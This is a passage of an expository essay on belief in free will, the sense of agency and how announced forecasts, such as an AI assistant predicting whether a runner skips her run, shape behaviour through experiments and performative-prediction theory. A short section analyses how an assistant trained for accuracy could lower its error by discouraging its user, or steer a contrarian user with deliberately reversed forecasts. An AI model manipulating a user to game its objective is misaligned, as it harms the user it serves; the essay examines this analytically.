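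The article also describes a survey of 8,917 people in 44 countries. The more strongly respondents believed in free will, the more punishment they thought people deserved for lying or behaving selfishly. This fits the idea that belief in free will makes people harsher, but the survey can't show which causes which, since people who like to see wrongdoers punished may find the belief attractive.

### A large effect on mood

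*Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (Diel, van der Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested whether people who believe in free will feel better from day to day. The first two followed people in ordinary life, and the third was an experiment with 1,053 people.

In the experiment, participants read a short text for or against free will and imagined that its content was true. They then chose three of six statements that fitted the text and applied to their own lives, and described a personal experience for each. Each time, they then rated their mood on a seven-point scale, where 7 was the best. *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports an average rating of 5.20 in the group that read the text for free will and 3.25 in the group that read the text against it (d = 1.77).

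This difference may have come from the memories participants recalled rather than from a change in belief. Besides reading different texts, one group recalled occasions when they had acted freely, and the other recalled occasions when they had not. Someone who describes choosing to move to a new city will probably feel better than someone who describes staying in a bad job because she needed the money, and this might be so even if neither had ever heard an argument about free will. If changed belief did cause the difference, disbelief in free will would be a serious threat to well-being.

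The size of the effect supports this explanation. When planning the experiment, Diel and colleagues calculated the sample size needed to detect an effect of 0.138, based on the replication by Holzmeister and colleagues. They found a difference of 1.77, almost 13 times as large. In the meta-analysis, combining a text with statements changed belief by 0.79 standard deviations on average. For belief alone to explain the difference in mood, a change of one standard deviation in belief would have to shift mood by about 2.2 standard deviations (1.77 / 0.79).

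The results from everyday life suggest a far weaker link. In the first study, 429 people in Germany reported several times a day whether they felt good or bad, and 79% of the reports were good. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of belief in free will was associated with 15% higher odds of feeling good, which would correspond to about 81% good reports instead of 79%.

The manipulation check showed only that participants recognised which texts and statements supported free will, which they could do without changing their minds. To separate the effects of belief and memory, researchers could have both groups describe the same kind of event after reading the different texts. The experiments on forgiveness did this by having everyone in a given experiment recall the same kind of wrongdoing. Researchers could also add a group that recalls times of little choice without reading anything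 about free will. If this group felt just as bad as the group that read the text against free will, the text would not be needed to explain the result.

The experiment may still be relevant to forecasts for a different reason. An assistant that regularly reminds the runner of the evenings when she did not follow her plans could lower her mood by making her dwell on them, whatever she believes about free will. In that case, a gentler message might help more than a defence of free will.

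The link in ordinary life may also have another explanation. Diel and colleagues accounted for several other differences between people, including self-control and life satisfaction, but apparently not for how much control people felt they had over their lives. *The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being* (2018) found that a sense of personal control confounds the link between belief in free will and well-being. People who feel in control of their lives may be both happier and more willing to agree that free will exists, without the belief itself improving their mood.

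## What changes the feeling of being in control

A sense of control may make people more likely to believe in free will, but the worry about forecasts is justified only if doubts about free will can weaken the sense of control. How likely this is depends on what produces that sense.

### How the sense of agency arises

The best-known account, the comparator model, comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, set out its steps. For the runner turning left at the bridge, they would be roughly these:

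1. She has a goal, which is to be on the left-hand path.
2. Her brain turns the goal into commands to her muscles.
3. Her brain also uses a copy of the commands to predict what she will see and feel when she moves.
4. She moves, and sees and feels the result.
5. Her brain compares the result with the prediction. If they match, she feels that she made the turn. If a dog has dragged her to the right, they don't match and the feeling weakens.

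The brain needs the prediction because it would correct its errors too slowly if it relied on feedback alone, as *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains.

Unlike the assistant's forecast, this prediction covers a fraction of a second, and the runner isn't aware of making it. The assistant may have predicted at noon that she would turn left at the bridge, but that forecast creates no mismatch between the movement she commands and what she then sees.

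Schreiner and colleagues doubt that the feeling depends on this prediction at all. In two experiments with 16 people each, participants used a pen to aim an invisible cursor at a target, with their arms hidden under a cloak. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the researchers sometimes showed the wrong colour when the cursor landed inside the target or just outside it. Participants felt more control when the target turned green, whether or not they had moved correctly. Under the comparator model, those who had missed should have felt little control when they saw green, because their brains would have predicted a miss. The researchers conclude that people feel in control when the result matches their goal.

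If so, a runner who meant to go out but stays on the sofa may well feel less in control, though she would feel that way even without a forecast.

The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed a rival theory, called apparent mental causation, in which people infer that they caused an action. As *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes the theory, people make this inference if they thought of the action beforehand, if the thought fits the action, and if nothing else seems to have caused it.

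*Vicarious agency* (2004) reports an experiment in which participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. Participants felt more control over the hands when they heard an instruction before each movement, but not when the instruction came afterwards.

Hearing in advance what is about to happen can increase people's sense of control, even over the movements of someone else's hands. A forecast also puts the thought of an action in the runner's mind before she acts, so it might make the action feel more like her own. But it could have the opposite effect if she starts to see the assistant as a competing cause, for example by thinking that the noon message, and not just her tiredness, made her stay in.

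### The immediate feeling and the later judgement

Both theories may be right about different things. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* separates the feeling of agency, a basic sensation that accompanies a movement, from the judgement of agency, a conscious evaluation of whether one caused something. The runner has the feeling as she ties her laces, and makes the judgement when her partner asks whether she really decided to stay in.

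People seem to judge whether they are in control by combining several kinds of evidence, giving more weight to whatever is most reliable at the time. According to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, signals from movement matter most for the immediate experience of control, while context and beliefs matter more when people evaluate it later. A forecast is part of the context, so it could plausibly affect the later judgement, but it is much less likely to change how an action such as tying shoelaces feels at the time.

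The judgement is also more relevant to the worry. Deciding not to run involves no particular movement and no immediate result to compare with a prediction. If the runner denies responsibility, it will be because of what she concludes about the evening, even if every movement she made felt like her own.

### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers usually measure the judgement by asking people how much control they felt, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers are easy to interpret, but people may give the ones they think the researchers expect. Many researchers measure the immediate feeling using intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived time between a voluntary action and its effect.

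*Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* (Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues, 2014) used the standard method. Students watched a clock hand that went round every three seconds. In some blocks they pressed a key whenever they liked, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. In other blocks they judged a press that produced no tone, or a tone that came without a press. The table shows their average judgements on one timeline, with the press at zero.

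| | Actual time | Judged time when each event occurred alone | Judged time when the press produced the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 0 ms | 0 ms | 26 ms |
| Tone | 250 ms | 308 ms | 246 ms |
| Gap between them | 250 ms | 308 ms | 220 ms |

When the press produced the tone, it seemed to happen 26 milliseconds later and the tone 62 milliseconds earlier. Adding the two shifts gives the binding score:

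(26 − 0) + (308 − 246) = 88 ms

Researchers usually interpret a higher score as a stronger sense of agency, but critics object that binding tracks causation in general. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that two events seem closer together whenever people think one caused the other, even if nobody intended anything. If a machine pressed the key, an onlooker might also hear the tone as earlier than it was. The two shifts are also uncorrelated, so their sum may combine two different processes.

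Defenders reply that a careful comparison can avoid the first problem. If the press causes the tone equally reliably in two conditions, a difference in binding can't come from a difference in causation. This argument works only if people also perceive the causal link equally well in both conditions. Someone who pays less attention to the tone might show less binding without feeling any less in control.

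Binding and ratings also often give different results. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, found that the two diverged in a task where actions produced their outcomes only some of the time. A change in binding is therefore weak evidence that someone would describe herself as less in control.

### Whether belief in free will affects the feeling

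In 2011 the psychologists Henk Aarts and Kees van den Bos compared people with strong and weak beliefs in free will. According to Lynn and colleagues, the strong believers showed more intentional binding. They were also more influenced by primes, brief cues about an outcome that the researchers presented beforehand, and were especially likely to feel that they had produced the outcome when it matched the cue.

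The study was correlational, so the feeling may have strengthened the belief instead. Lynn and colleagues, including Aarts, therefore tried to change the belief. They tested 52 students at Ghent University, 51 of whom completed two sessions a week apart. These students read Crick's attack on free will in one session and his neutral passage on consciousness in the other. Comparing each student's two sessions removes differences between individuals, which are large in this task.

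Binding averaged 100 milliseconds when people had read the neutral passage and 77 milliseconds when they had read the attack on free will. The researchers report this difference as significant (p = 0.048), but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test gives p = 0.097. A new study of the same design would need about 140 people, almost three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this size.

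Lynn and colleagues also split the students by whether their belief in free will had risen after they read the text attacking it. Binding fell from 107 to 71 milliseconds among the 40 whose belief hadn't risen. It rose from 76 to 97 among the 11 whose belief had, though this rise was not significant. The pattern fits the idea that belief affects binding, but the researchers did not assign students to these groups. A student who was tired or bored in one session might have reported less belief in free will and also paid less attention to the clock.

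Reading that free will is an illusion did not change the students' explicit judgements of what they had caused. In this part of the study, students first learned that each of two keys produced a square of a different colour. The researchers then told them that the computer would sometimes produce the square, and asked how sure they were that they had caused it. The square's colour and timing both gave clues, so students had no reason to answer differently after reading the text. The task is therefore a poor test of the runner's judgement about her evening, which has no such clues.

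These two studies are weak evidence that people's beliefs affect how much control they feel. Even if the 23-millisecond difference is real, it is a difference in when people perceived a tone, and changes in belief after reading such texts may not last beyond the experiment.

### Taking control away in a video game

The psychologists Nel Tavernier, David Wisniewski and Marcel Brass tested the connection in the opposite direction, by reducing people's control and then asking them about free will. *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* (2023) reports two preregistered studies, with 149 and 450 participants, in which players drove a courier's car and could collect one of two packages at each fork in the road.

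Some players steered freely. For others, the arrow keys worked but invisible walls forced the car towards one of the packages. In a third group the car followed a fixed route whatever the players pressed. After five minutes of this, they answered questions about the game and about free will. In the larger study, the averages were as follows:

| | Free choice | Invisible walls | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
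| Felt control over the car (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Felt responsibility for one's actions (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| General belief in free will (5 to 35) | 22.3 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

Players who lost control noticed it and felt less responsible, but general belief in free will was almost identical in all three groups. In the smaller study, the questionnaire was about the inhabitants of Erta instead of people in general, and belief in free will averaged 24.9 after free choice and about 18 in the other two groups. Players seem to have drawn a conclusion about the game without applying it to people in general. A researcher who relied on a questionnaire about general belief in free will could therefore miss a large loss of felt control.

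By the fifth minute of the larger study, players on the fixed route pressed the arrow keys about 11 times, compared with 39 for those who steered freely. Players with invisible walls averaged 44, slightly more than the free group, although Tavernier and colleagues describe key pressing as declining with each loss of control. Some of those 44 presses may have been attempts to get past a wall. But players pressed much less only when the keys had no effect on the car. Those who felt less control but could still steer kept pressing, which counts against the idea that a weaker feeling of control leads directly to less effort.

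### Machines that help or act early

Automation takes away some control by design. In a review of driving automation, surgical assistance and remotely operated machines, Wen and Imamizu found that people often felt less agency when they shared control with a machine than when they worked alone (cited in Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026, *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*).

But help can also make people feel more in control. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* reports an experiment in which people used two keys to steer a moving dot towards a square. In one condition, the computer ignored their mistaken key presses. The dot then followed their key presses less often but reached the square more efficiently, and they felt more in control. This fits Schreiner's finding that people judge their control largely by whether they get the result they wanted.

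Schreiner and colleagues cite research in which people accepted responsibility for typing errors on the screen that they hadn't made. By the same logic, someone whose phone completes a word correctly may feel that she wrote it, though a completion she didn't want would be more noticeable.

In *Humans progressively feel agency over events triggered before their actions* (2023), Toma, Mattout and colleagues had 109 people play an online game in which they raced a computer to click on a target, which set off an animation. An algorithm used each player's earlier movements and the start of the current one to predict when they would click, and set off the animation just before the click. In the trials the researchers analysed, the animation began an average of 78 milliseconds before the click.

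Players nevertheless said that they had clicked first in 74% of these trials. They said so less often when the animation came earlier, so they were not just claiming every win. The share of animations they claimed grew over about 40 minutes, even after the researchers accounted for the algorithm's improving accuracy. In this game, most players did not feel displaced by a machine that predicted their movements and acted on the predictions.

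Players may have given some of these answers because a gap of 78 milliseconds is hard to perceive and because they wanted to win. They also didn't know that an algorithm was predicting their clicks, and might have withdrawn some of their claims if they had known. In the terms used for assistants, this was a private forecast that the machine acted on.

After each block of trials, the players also rated how often they had beaten the computer. These ratings did not rise with practice. They were lower among the 42 players who later mentioned penalties or a frustrating experience (3.1 out of 5, against 3.6 for the rest), although these players had received no more warnings than the others. The two groups' answers on individual trials did not differ in this way. Frustration may affect the judgements people make after a block more than those they make on each trial, and a discouraging forecast might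 do the same.

An old story suggests that being anticipated can also be disturbing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard of an experiment by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter in which patients with electrodes in their brains pressed a button to advance a slide projector. The button was a dummy, and signals from their brains changed the slides just before they pressed it. The patients were reportedly startled that the projector seemed to anticipate their decisions. But nobody published the experiment, and Dennett later said that it was difficult to replicate.

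### A partner that watches and a partner that can act

Le, Burke and Bayliss separated a machine's presence from its power to intervene. Participants had to press the space bar to stop a growing circle before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the most. They played some blocks alone and others with Bobby, a computer partner pictured as a smiling face. Bobby could also stop the circle, but did so only when it was nearly full size, and on no more than about three trials in ten.

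After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The researchers analysed only trials in which the participant had stopped the circle. Even so, ratings in the first experiment, with 123 people, averaged lower with Bobby (63.5) than alone (68.7).

The second experiment, with 102 people, added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. Participants also estimated the time between the tone that followed their press and the circle's change of colour by holding down the space bar for as long as the gap had seemed to last. A score below 1 means the gap seemed shorter than it was.

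| | Rated control (1 to 100) | Reproduced gap / actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Playing alone | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 62.0 | 0.84 |

The feeling of control fell by almost ten points when Bobby could act, but by less than two points when Bobby only watched, and that smaller drop was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 4.6 points, so watching had at most a small effect.

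Binding showed the opposite effect from the ratings, as the gap seemed shorter when Bobby could act than when people played alone, which is usually interpreted as a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues suggest that pressing the key felt more like a choice when participants could have left it to Bobby. However, binding did not differ significantly between the blocks where Bobby watched and those where it could intervene, so the evidence that the effect depended on Bobby's ability to act is weaker than for the ratings.

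The lower ratings may also have been reasonable. Someone who shares a task with a partner controls less of it overall, and participants may have had this in mind even on the trials where they acted. Le and colleagues offer a different explanation, taken from earlier work with human partners, that having to guess what someone else will do makes one's own decision harder.

In earlier experiments, Francesca Ciardo and colleagues found a similar drop when a physical robot could stop a balloon from bursting, but not with a mechanical pump. People may need to see a machine as having intentions before it makes them feel less in control. If so, a chatty assistant could weaken people's sense of control more than a silent app that does the same things. However, Le and colleagues found no sign that people more inclined to see machines as humanlike reacted more strongly to Bobby.

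### The scanner that read or influenced thoughts

Bobby watched what people did but did not predict it. A 2016 experiment by the psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues at McGill University comes closer to a forecast, because participants believed a machine had access to their choices. The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) describes the procedure.

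The researchers told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was a dummy of the kind laboratories use for rehearsals, but participants went through a realistic safety check and calibration. In the mind-reading task, they lay in the scanner and silently chose any two-digit number. The machine then appeared to identify it, and a researcher appeared to write the result on a clipboard. Participants said their number aloud, and the researcher turned the clipboard round to show the same number.

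In the mind-influencing task, the researcher appeared to write down a number that the machine would put into the participant's head. Participants again chose a number silently and then named it, and it matched the one on the clipboard. Both tasks probably used the same magic trick, in which the researcher hears the number and then secretly writes it with a piece of pencil lead hidden on the thumb.

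Participants therefore did and saw nearly the same things in both tasks, and they chose freely each time. The main difference was that in one task they thought their choice had determined the machine's number, and in the other they thought the machine's number had determined their choice. They reported less control over their choices in the influencing task and took longer to make them.

A second study found the same pattern and included interviews. One participant said that a number had "popped in" to their head, and others described a force or a voice pulling them away from the number they had in mind. Nothing had influenced their choices, so believing that a machine was steering them was enough to make some people feel that it was.

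The researchers left out a few people who doubted that the scanner was influencing them, so the result applies to people who believed the story. The average effect would probably be smaller if the sceptics were included. The choices were also arbitrary. People have little reason to pick 47 over 62, so they can easily imagine that the number came from somewhere else. The runner can point to her late meeting and her bad night's sleep, so she may be harder to persuade that the assistant chose for her.

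Participants in the experiment felt more control when a machine read their choice than when it seemed to cause it. The experiment had no task without a machine, so reading might still have lowered felt control somewhat compared with choosing a number alone at home. Participants also learned what the machine had "read" only after they had chosen, whereas the runner hears her forecast six hours before she has to decide.

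### Being foreseen and being interfered with

The evidence suggests that interference, real or imagined, lowers people's sense of control. It had this effect in the video game, with Bobby and in the dummy scanner, though the tasks were quite different. The evidence that being predicted has little effect is less direct. Toma's players didn't know about the forecasts, Bobby made none, and Olson's participants heard the result too late to respond to it. A direct test would compare people who hear no forecast, people who hear one from a machine that can only forecast, and people who hear the same forecast from a machine that can also intervene.

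Until someone runs that test, it is most reasonable to expect that an accurate forecast alone would lower a user's feeling of control little, if at all, and that its effect would depend on whether she thinks the forecaster is steering her. Assistants that can also intervene would then be the greater concern, since Bobby lowered people's ratings even on trials where it did nothing.

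## What a forecast leaves open once the person has heard it

Unlike the people in the dummy scanner, the runner hears her forecast before she decides, so the message becomes one of the causes of what she does. If the assistant based its forecast on Tuesdays when it sent no message, the forecast may not hold for a Tuesday when it sends one.

### When an announcement can be accurate

Let p be the chance of a skipped run that the assistant announces, and let r(p) be the chance that she skips after hearing it. The announcement is accurate only if:

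r(p) = p

This means that if the assistant announces a 60% chance of skipping on many Tuesdays, she skips on about 60% of them. A forecast the person never hears is easier to get right, because it can't affect what they do.

Suppose that the runner skips 80% of her runs when she hears nothing, and that she is mildly defiant. The higher the chance she hears, the less likely she is to skip:

r(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

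Her chance of skipping is 80% before she hears the forecast, but falls to 48% (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8) once the assistant tells her that figure. For the forecast to remain accurate after she hears it, the announced probability p must equal 0.8 − 0.4p, so p is about 57%.

A mildly compliant runner moves towards whatever she hears:

r(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

For her, the only accurate announcement is 75%.

A contrarian runner always does the opposite of the likelier forecast. She goes if she hears 50% or more and stays in if she hears less. No announcement is accurate for her, since 49% makes her certain to skip and 50% makes her certain to go. (If she tossed a coin on hearing exactly 50%, that one announcement would be accurate.)

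| Runner | Skips after hearing 20% | Skips after hearing 50% | Skips after hearing 80% | Accurate announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly defiant | 72% | 60% | 48% | 57% |
| Mildly compliant | 42% | 60% | 78% | 75% |
| Contrarian | 100% | 0% | 0% | None |

These formulas are invented, and only experiments can show how strongly real people comply with forecasts or defy them. But the formulas illustrate how hearing a forecast can change what its accuracy means. Defiance makes the runner harder to predict. The accurate announcement of 57% is not much better than a coin toss, whereas an assistant that always expected a skip and kept silent would be right 80% of the time.

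Compliance can hide an assistant's mistakes. If it wrongly tells the compliant runner that she is 95% likely to skip, she skips 87% of the time, so the forecast looks only slightly too high. Yet she skips 12 percentage points more often than she would after the accurate announcement. A good record with announced forecasts is therefore weaker evidence that an assistant understands its user than an equally good record with forecasts the user never hears.

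### The mathematics of public predictions

Economists faced this problem long before AI assistants, because a published price forecast can change the price. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election polls, used a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. They were answering the claim that social scientists cannot make correct predictions in public.

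For a single probability, a drawing shows why. The announced chance, p, runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting chance, r(p), runs up the side, so accurate announcements lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Since no chance can be below 0% or above 100%, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, but the contrarian's curve misses it because it jumps from 100% to 0%.

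Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find an announcement that stays accurate once people hear it, forecasters would need to know the whole response, including how far people believe them. The runner's assistant would have to know how much she trusts it, and her trust may change every time it is right or wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

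A smooth response is also easier to assume for a crowd than for one person. If a poll figure rises by one point, a few more voters may change their minds, and the total changes slightly. A single runner either goes or stays home, so her r(p) describes how often she would skip her run across many similar Tuesdays. If she has a firm threshold, such as going whenever the assistant forecasts that she will probably skip, r(p) jumps at that threshold.

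### Assistants that learn from their own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that result from its use, so retraining it on those data would not change it.

Retraining can lead to such a point even if nobody knows r(p). Suppose the assistant first tells the defiant runner 80%, sees over many weeks that she skips 48% of the time, and then announces 48%. If it keeps updating this way, its next forecasts would be about 61%, 56% and 58%, approaching 57%. They converge because her skip rate changes by only 0.4 points for each point of change in the announcement. If it changed by more than the announcement did, the corrections could overshoot further each time. Perdomo and colleagues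 worked out conditions under which retraining converges, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously from new data.

Full retraining would make the assistant's forecast for the contrarian runner swing between a 0% and a 100% chance of skipping. If the assistant instead made smaller and smaller corrections, its forecasts would end up close to 50%. That would match how often she skips overall, but each evening's forecast would still favour the wrong outcome.

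For some people, more than one forecast would prove accurate if they heard it. For example, an easily discouraged runner might skip 95% of her runs if she hears that her chance of skipping is 80% or more, and 40% otherwise. Forecasts of 40% and 95% would then both be accurate, and which one she hears would largely decide whether she keeps running.

Training an assistant only for accuracy could favour the worse outcome for her. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a skip as 1 and a run as 0. If the announced chance of a skip, p, is accurate, this average is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 40% and 0.05 at 95%. The assistant would lower its error by discouraging her, because she would become more predictable.

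*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests a remedy in which the system treats the outcome as fixed during each training step and adjusts only its prediction. It would then gain nothing by pushing the outcome towards something easier to predict. It could still settle on either announcement, depending on where it started. If it began at 50%, she would skip 40% of the time, so its forecast would move to 40% and stay there. If it began at 90%, it would settle at 95%.

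The assistant's data also would not reveal that another accurate announcement was possible. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview of the field, compares stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data they produce counts against them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model's error can be much larger than the smallest achievable error. But in the discouraged runner's case, the announcement with the smallest error would be the one that keeps her at home.

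Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. Similarly, if the noon message gets the runner out of the house, it has served its purpose even though the forecast was wrong.

An assistant could also announce a correct forecast in other forms. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proves that an answer consistent with its own effects always exists if it may be a set of values instead of one number. For the contrarian, such a set would presumably have to include both going and staying, so she would learn little from it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes forecasts of the form "if this, then that", like climate projections for different levels of pollution. The assistant might say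 that the runner goes on 70% of evenings when she packs her shoes in the morning and on 10% when she doesn't. She could respond by packing her shoes, and the forecast could still be correct, provided that hearing it affects whether she runs only by affecting whether she packs them.

### Why defiance does not refute determinism

A simple device can do the opposite of whatever is predicted, as Ismael (2019) shows in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. A box with a red and a green light can flash red whenever someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green whenever the prediction is "red". A few lines of code could do the same, and both could be fully deterministic. The contrarian runner may still feel that she has proved something about free will because she can do the opposite of whatever the assistant announces.

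This seems to conflict with Laplace's idea of an intelligence that could calculate the whole future of a deterministic world. If that intelligence had to reveal its prediction to the box, the prediction would always be wrong. Ismael answers that the laws fix the future only in combination with the total state of the world, which no predictor inside the world can know. However many facts it collects, it can't rule out the existence of something else that might affect the outcome. In relativistic physics, influences from places the predictor could not yet have heard from may also arrive before the event happens.

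The other part applies to assistants too. When the predictor reveals its forecast, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the event. To predict the box, it would first have to predict its own prediction, and each answer would require another prediction. An outsider doesn't have this difficulty. If the runner's partner sees the noon message over her shoulder and knows that she is a contrarian, he can confidently predict that she will run, as long as he doesn't tell her.

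Her defiance can therefore be perfectly predictable, and it has ordinary causes, including the message and her dislike of being told what she will do. It can also make her easy to control, since an assistant could get her to run just by telling her that she probably wouldn't.

In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that even if a scientist could calculate a person's choice from the state of her brain, the person would not be bound to accept the prediction as settled, because believing it would change the brain state used in the calculation. The scientist might correct the prediction to allow for this change, but it would then be right only if the person believed it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it.

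Alvin Goldman replied to arguments of this kind in 1968 by imagining a man who finds a book describing his whole life, including his reactions to reading it. The book could be correct if its writer had allowed for those reactions. In the terms used above, the writer would have found an announcement for which r(p) = p. Such an announcement exists for some readers, but not for one who is determined and able to do the opposite of whatever he reads.

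None of this settles whether determinism is true or whether it would rule out free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are alarmed by the thought that, under determinism, the distant past controls them like marionettes, whether or not anyone can predict what they will do. An incompatibilist would not be reassured by being able to prove her assistant wrong. Ismael holds that the ability to override a revealed prediction is a large part of what people mean by freedom. But the box can do that too, so whatever makes people freer than the box must also involve their capacity to act for reasons.

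### Why a forecast does not make deciding pointless

Most users do not want to defy their assistants. Suppose the runner wants to go tonight, hears that she has an 80% chance of skipping, and concludes that deciding is pointless. This is the fatalist's mistake, and her own record can show why it is wrong.

Suppose that on five of her last 20 Tuesdays she had firmly decided by noon to run, and she went on four of them. On the other 15 she was undecided and never went. She skipped 16 runs out of 20, so the forecast of an 80% chance of skipping is correct. But when she had decided to run, she went 80% of the time. The forecast chance of skipping is high largely because she so seldom decides to run. If she takes it as proof that deciding makes no difference, she is treating an average over two kinds of day as if it applied equally to both.

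She may have made her decisions on days when she had slept well and had no late meeting, so the figures don't prove that a decision tonight would give her an 80% chance of going. Still, they give her no reason to think that deciding is useless.

Richard Holton rejects the more general argument that determinism gives people reason to resign themselves to what is coming, because what they do can still make a difference to what happens. The argument is more tempting if it starts from predictability. If someone already knows that the runner will skip her run, it may seem too late for her to decide anything. Holton denies that what people will do can in general be known in advance, and Ismael lists this denial among the uses philosophers have made of the puzzle about defiance. The runner has a simpler answer, since a forecast that leaves a one-in-five chance of her going is not knowledge that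 she will stay in.

Ismael also explains why the question "What will she decide?" is different for the person deciding. An observer can get the answer wrong, but she answers by deciding, which makes her answer correct. Ismael therefore describes a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, while admitting that it guarantees only the decision, not the act. People nearly always carry out a decision to raise a hand a second from now, but a decision about how much to exercise this month is less reliable because willpower may fail.

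### A fact to plan around or a question to settle

The runner can decide to go, but she also has good evidence that people who know her would bet against it. In *The Encounter with Nothingness*, an extract from his 1943 book *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a gambler in a similar position who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he approaches the table, he realises with anguish that nothing, including yesterday's resolution, prevents him from gambling. He remembers his reasons, the threat of ruin and his family's disappointment, but they will stop him only if he makes them his own again.

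The same thought helps the runner, since her past lapses can't make her stay any more than her past resolutions can make her go. Sartre is describing how the choice appears to the person who faces it, and does not offer the gambler's anguish as a proof of freedom. He says that his description would stand even if hidden psychological causes determined what people do.

Richard Moran uses the gambler to distinguish two standpoints people can take towards themselves. The gambler takes the theoretical standpoint when he treats his resolution not to gamble as a psychological fact about himself, with a certain strength, and his history suggests that it may not last. He takes the deliberative standpoint when he treats the resolution as a commitment and asks whether gambling is worth it. Moran thinks people need both, because a gambler who only estimates the strength of his resolution has stopped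 deciding, and one who ignores his history may gamble again.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe a marathon that allots its places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running, so a bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But you can sensibly decide to run if you get a place, whereas it makes no sense to decide to run if you turn out to run, because running, unlike getting a place, is up to you.

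They would still consider the second 80% when deciding whether the marathon is worth attempting and how to prepare, for example by joining a training group, but they don't treat it as a reason to give up. An injured ankle on the day would be a reason not to run, since running could make it worse, but merely wanting to stay in bed would not. By this standard, the noon message gives the runner no reason to stay in, though it may give her a reason to ask her partner to ring the doorbell at six.

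Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, goes further and argues that people may sometimes believe against the evidence. He imagines a smoker who decides to quit, knowing that most people need several attempts. Believing she will succeed goes against the statistics, but Marušić thinks that if she doesn't believe it, her decision isn't serious and she can't sincerely tell her family that she has stopped. He argues that people should base beliefs about their own future acts on practical reasons, as long as those acts are up to them. He counts an act as up to someone if she can fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking meets this test, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because even a good candidate can lose to better ones.

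An obvious objection is that this is wishful thinking. The smoker's doctor has the same evidence and should expect a relapse, and it is hard to see why wanting to quit should entitle the smoker to expect anything else. Marušić replies that the smoker must still take the evidence into account when she decides what to do and how. He also allows such beliefs only about matters in her power, so his view would not justify believing in God because the belief is comforting.

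The reply is less convincing when other people depend on the forecast. If the runner tells her partner that she will definitely be at the park and then doesn't come, he may stand in the rain for half an hour. *Promising to Try* (2015) discusses a more modest option, promising only to try. Marušić sees a dilemma in this. If trying means resisting temptation until the run is done, the promise goes against the evidence as much as before. If it means less, the commitment is too weak.

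A simpler solution is to separate intending from believing. The runner can firmly intend to go and still think she may well not, which is roughly what people mean by "I'm going tonight, but you know what I'm like." Marušić rejects this option because someone who expects to fail has reason to prepare for failure, and doing so seems to show that she isn't serious. But some preparations show the opposite. A smoker who stays away from her usual bar takes her decision more seriously than one who trusts herself to resist, and a runner who tells her partner not to wait past ten past six can still be doing her best to get there by six.

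Sometimes the evidence should change the decision. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never get round to writing the review if he accepted. He could write it, and it is up to him whether he does, but many philosophers think he should decline, because accepting would leave the book without a review. A forecast of failure matters most in cases like his, where trying and failing is worse than not trying. The runner, by contrast, loses little if she sets out to run and ends up on the sofa.

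## What people do when told that their choice has been predicted

Only a few experiments have tested whether real people defy predictions of their own choices or comply with them. In some, participants hear the prediction before they choose, and only these experiments test the effect of an announced forecast. In others, participants learn only that a prediction exists, as if an AI assistant told a runner that it had written down what she would do tonight but wouldn't show her. These experiments test whether people behave differently when they think their choice has been predicted.

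### Defying a personality test

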